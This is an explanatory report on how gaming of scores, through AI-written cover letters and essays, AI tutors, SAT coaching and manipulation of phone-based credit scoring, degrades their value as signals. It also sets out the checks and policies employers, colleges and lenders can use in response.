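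These results are simulated and don't measure whom employers hired after 2022. The model assumes that effort is easier for able workers, and it infers ability from the effort and prices that workers chose. In the data, the share of jobs that workers completed after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in interviews, hiring, completed jobs, prices or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. These findings don't contradict the simulation, because totals could stay the same while the jobs went to different people. But they suggest that employers found other ways to fill their jobs, at least in the short run.

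### Admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used AI. Detection software flagged almost no essays before ChatGPT, but in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). AI use had little relation to applicants' standardised test results, so it was the kind of unequal gaming that muddles a score.

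Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity and less in substance. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay an applicant submitted was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. A typical user submitted 2.3 such essays, which corresponds to a chance about 3.5 points lower. Among applicants whose essays were equally good, the gap was about 6 points. Unmeasured differences between users and non-users could explain some of the difference in admission.

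The college did not use detection software, so any penalty had to come from readers' own suspicions. In an experiment, five admissions officers identified AI-written essays more accurately than chance, but detection software classified about a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI-written as human-written. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for quality and for whether AI had written them. Honest applicants whose writing resembles AI's may therefore be marked down too. The study covers only admissions decisions, so it doesn't show whether essays are now less informative about how students will do.

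### Homework and take-home exams

Unlike a cover letter, a take-home exam has a natural score, which is what the student would get unaided. A supervised exam roughly measures that score.

In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), researchers gave some students of mathematical proof an AI tutor before the others. The first group's homework scores rose by about 2.7 points relative to the second group's. Once everyone had the tutor, the difference shrank to about 1.1 points, which could be chance. Exam results did not improve. Unequal access had made the first group look better than it was. Equal access removed most of that distortion, although students within each group could still rely on the tutor to different degrees.

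*Argus* (2026) rates how likely students are to have used a language model for homework, and its results are more worrying. The students with the lowest ratings averaged 73.6% in their exams, while those with ratings above 50 averaged 42.5%. Either weaker students turn to AI more, or relying on it leaves them weaker. In both cases the students who know least get the most help, as in the job test where only the weaker pair prepared. In *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025), homework scores accounted for about 25% of the variation in midterm exam scores in business calculus, but only 4–8% in a third calculus course. These are different courses, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

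### What employers and colleges used instead

On Freelancer.com, employers gave more weight to workers' track records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and her chance of a conversation grew by 22%. A record of past jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one, and 84% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's later sample had never been hired on the site. Track records may also be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

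Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show in theory why employers might end up relying on credentials alone. As applicants with the same credentials differ more in how easily they can inflate an application, the best hiring rule comes closer to using only credentials. Qian and Yu assume that among applicants with equal credentials, gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which could make this assumption false.

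Other employers still read letters, but they judge them differently. *Labor market signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, finds that AI mainly improves the standard parts of a letter, which matter less to recruiters, so it does not get applicants more interviews. It also finds that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put a higher value on good letters that people had written themselves. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes companies that feel overwhelmed by applications and use AI tools to sort them.

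Colleges have moved some assessment back into supervised rooms. At Princeton, the number of scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). Outside help was a problem before AI. Students' requests to the homework site Chegg in five science and technical subjects nearly tripled between the summers of 2019 and 2020. But AI is harder to catch. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they could not distinguish AI solutions from students' work, even after learning which were which. The researchers recommend gradually giving take-home exams less weight and adding in-class tests. But educators value take-home exams for testing analysis and evaluation, which a short supervised exam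 may measure less well.

Banning AI can restore some of a signal's value if the ban works, but it may also discourage participation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After the site banned AI-generated content, its answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

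## What each view advises someone who uses a score

When AI made cover letters less useful, employers on Freelancer.com turned to track records, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Replacing a score has drawbacks, so anyone who relies on one should first find out whether gaming has made it less informative.

### Checking for damage

Three checks can help. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, with the result that each view leads one to expect.

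| Check | Everyone games equally | Gaming muddles the score | Skill at gaming is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people with equal scores from groups with more and less means of gaming | Equal later results | The group with more means does worse | The group with more means does as well or better |
| Compare how well the score predicts at low and high stakes | Equally well | Worse at high stakes | Better at high stakes, up to a point |
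| Add a second measure that is hard to game | It adds as much as it used to | It adds more than it used to | It adds no more than it used to |

The firm with the job test can make the first comparison from its own records. Suppose some of its staff come from a city with coaching centres and the rest from towns without any. If city staff who scored 80 do their jobs only as well as town staff who scored 74, coaching has probably added about six points to city scores without improving job performance. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the firm can see where applicants come from and subtract six from the city scores.

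Equal results, like those at the Ivy-Plus colleges, are harder to interpret because coaching may be just as uneven within each place, and because the firm sees results only for the people it hired.

The second comparison needs results from the same test at different stakes, such as for temporary and permanent posts. Worse predictions at high stakes suggest muddling, but they can also arise because the applicants differ less from one another. Suppose nobody games the test and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. If applicants for temporary posts have natural scores with a standard deviation of 8, R² is 0.80. If the firm rejects so many applicants for permanent posts beforehand that the standard deviation of natural scores among the rest is 4, R² falls to 0.50.

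When the stakes rise from 1 to 3.2, gaming lowers R² as much as narrowing the group does. But the typical error rises from 3.6 to 5.7 points with the higher stakes, while it falls from 3.6 to 2.8 in the narrower group. A rise in the typical error is therefore a better warning sign of gaming than a fall in R².

For the third check, the firm could give some applicants a supervised work sample. Suppose the sample alone accounts for half the variation in natural scores. Adding it to the test raises R² from 0.80 to 0.83 when stakes are 1, but from 0.50 to 0.67 when stakes are 3.2. A firm that saw the sample's contribution grow this much would have good reason to think the test had become less informative.

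The sample might also add more because the job had changed and the test no longer covered the right skills. Another difficulty is that applicants may not try hard if the sample doesn't count and will prepare for it if it does.

### Subtracting the average

If everyone inflates a score by about the same amount, the first view advises the observer to subtract that amount and keep using the score. The observer can also subtract a different amount for each group it can identify. *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, quotes a 2024 Dartmouth report that describes a similar adjustment. Dartmouth treats an SAT score of 1400 from a school in a poorer area with lower scores as a greater achievement than a 1400 from a richer, higher-scoring school.

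The evidence on college grades doesn't support favoring less advantaged applicants as a correction for coaching, because less advantaged students with a 1400 earned slightly lower grades than others with the same score. Favoring them makes more sense as credit for doing well in harder circumstances, which is a decision about whom the college wants to admit.

Subtraction also doesn't reduce the effort people spend on gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes this point about automated decisions. A firm that cares about its applicants' time may want to lower the stakes even if the score passes all three checks.

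### Making gaming visible, less rewarding or more equal

The second view advises the observer to reduce the differences in gaming that it cannot see. One way is to make them visible, as the American rules on executive pay did for managers' bonuses. Disclosure works only if people can't easily lie, and many applicants to the master's programme in public policy seem to have lied about their use of AI.

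Another way is to make a high score worth less to the person scored. An employer might use its test only to decide whom to interview, and a bank might stop sharing its credit scores with landlords, because borrowers who want to rent have another reason to inflate them. The stakes should not fall to zero, because people may then stop trying. Frankel and Kartik showed in 2021 that the observer can also gain by committing in advance to a smaller weight than its data would justify. In the job test at stakes of 3.2, a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.50 would cut the typical error from 5.7 to 5.4 points.

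Free coaching, such as the online practice that the College Board offers with the charity Khan Academy, could make gaming more equal, but it can muddle scores further if only some students use it. In the earlier SAT example, 23% of students gained 70 points from coaching and R² was 0.92. The table shows how R² changes as more students get the same help.

| Share of students with coaching | R² for the natural score |
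|---|---|
| 23% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 77% | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.98 |

Free coaching would have to reach more than three quarters of students before the college learned more from the scores than it did at the start. If coaching adds only 17 points, which is Domingue and Briggs's main estimate, R² is above 0.99 at any level of uptake, so there is almost no lost information to restore. Free coaching could still be justified on grounds of fairness, especially if most of the new users come from poorer families.

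Making help free doesn't ensure that everyone uses it, as the SAT fee waivers showed. Practice set during school lessons would probably come closer to equal use than a website that students have to seek out. An evaluation would need to report who practised as well as how much they gained, because students who choose to practise may differ from the rest, just as those who take paid courses may.

### Measuring how easily people can change each input

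Many scores combine several inputs, and an observer can rely less on those that people can easily change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use data on phone use to decide how much to lend. Borrowers have learned to exploit such systems. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day, according to a news report the paper cites.

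Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them weekly. In the early weeks, some participants got a fixed payment and others a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated how easy each behaviour was to change. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would lead to only about two more calls.

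In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two rules. The standard rule used whatever best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to game. For income, it rewarded making calls and receiving texts, and penalised sending texts. The second rule accounted for gaming. For income, it ignored texts received, cut the penalty for sending texts by about three quarters, and added a small penalty for evening texts.

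Some participants learned only which trait the app was meant to detect, while others also saw the rule and an earnings calculator. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a rule: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

The next table pools all the traits and gives the typical difference between each person's payment and what they would have received if the app had known the trait.

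| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants saw the rule, the version that accounted for gaming had an 11% smaller error than the one that didn't, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

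The results also show the value of keeping a rule secret, as many companies do. Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%, and people who did not see the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But secrecy protects a rule only until people work it out, and European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. If a company showed people its rule but also switched to one that allowed for gaming, its error would rise by only about 9%.

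The experiment supports the second view more than the first. Participants who saw the standard rule earned 42 cents more on average than those who saw the other rule. If the other rule paid the right amount on average, subtracting 42 cents from everyone's payment would have closed only about 4% of the gap between the two rules' squared errors. Björkegren and colleagues' model could predict which rules would do badly only when it included hidden differences in gaming ability. Without them, it did no better than a model that assumed nobody would change their behaviour.

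People near the top (the 90th percentile) found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom (the 10th), but the researchers could not trace most of this difference to any trait they tried. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than everyone else, and no other trait explained more. Comparing groups, as in the first check, would have missed most of the uneven gaming.

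The score predicted poorly. Phone use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Participants also had only a week to respond to each rule, whereas borrowers may have months to learn. The method is also expensive because it involves paying people to game each input. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how others would respond instead, but the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment.

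### Whether to stop collecting the score

A college that thinks coaching has spoiled its admissions test could let applicants withhold their scores. In 2019, a third of the more than 900 colleges that accepted the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. Dessein and colleagues argue that a college should never gain by seeing fewer scores if it can use them however it likes.

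Suppose a college makes scores optional. Among applicants with a certain record, it admits 60% of those who send a score of 1400 and 30% of those who send no score. It could instead require every applicant to send a score and say whether she would have withheld it if allowed. The college would then ignore the scores of those who say yes and admit 30% of those with that record. Applicants would face the same choices and chances as before, so the same people would apply and they would prepare just as much. The college would be no worse off, and it could probably do better by making some use of the scores it had ignored.

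This argument works even if some groups get lower scores and students differ, in ways the college can't see, in how easily they can prepare. Muddling therefore makes a score less useful but does not by itself justify refusing to look at it.

The argument assumes that preparation is the only burden the test puts on applicants. If the test deters good applicants, the college has to weigh losing them against knowing more about the others. Dessein and colleagues think the burden of sitting the test is small outside a pandemic, since the SAT takes about three hours and low-income students can avoid the $60 fee. But students may overestimate it, and some refuse on principle to apply to colleges that require a test. A college might also drop its requirement to convince applicants that it cares about qualities that tests don't measure.

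A college may also gain without choosing better students. If only applicants with high scores submit them, the college can report a higher average and move up in published rankings.

For a heavily gamed score, the most important assumption is that the college can choose how much weight to give it. The college may not have full control, because a government might impose a rule or the public might object when it rejects applicants with high scores. Admissions officers may also trust scores more than the college wants them to, or rely on them to avoid the slow work of reading the rest of an application.

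In the job test example, if the firm's managers keep using the old weight of 0.8 at stakes of 3.2, the typical error grows to 10.4 points, compared with 8 points without a test. A firm that can't change its managers' habits would do better to drop the test.

A test-optional policy also depends on applicants believing that the college will not hold a missing score against them. If they doubted this, those with good scores would send them, colleges would assume that missing scores were low, and eventually almost everyone would have to send one. Many applicants seem to have believed it in 2022–23, when 43% of students using the Common Application sent no score.

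### Leaving useful gaming alone

If the checks suggest that skill at gaming is worth having, the third view advises leaving the gaming alone, at least until a further rise in the stakes makes predictions worse. An observer can also choose inputs that the people it wants can change more easily than others can. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming improved predictions when the people who found it easy were also those who deserved the better decision, and a rule designed to take this into account did better still.

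The Kenyan experiment did not test whether gaming can make people better candidates, because sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income. Björkegren and colleagues leave out of their model cases where gaming improves the person, such as a student who games a test by studying and learns something. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. A lender that rewards such saving encourages gaming, but a borrower with savings is also better able to repay.
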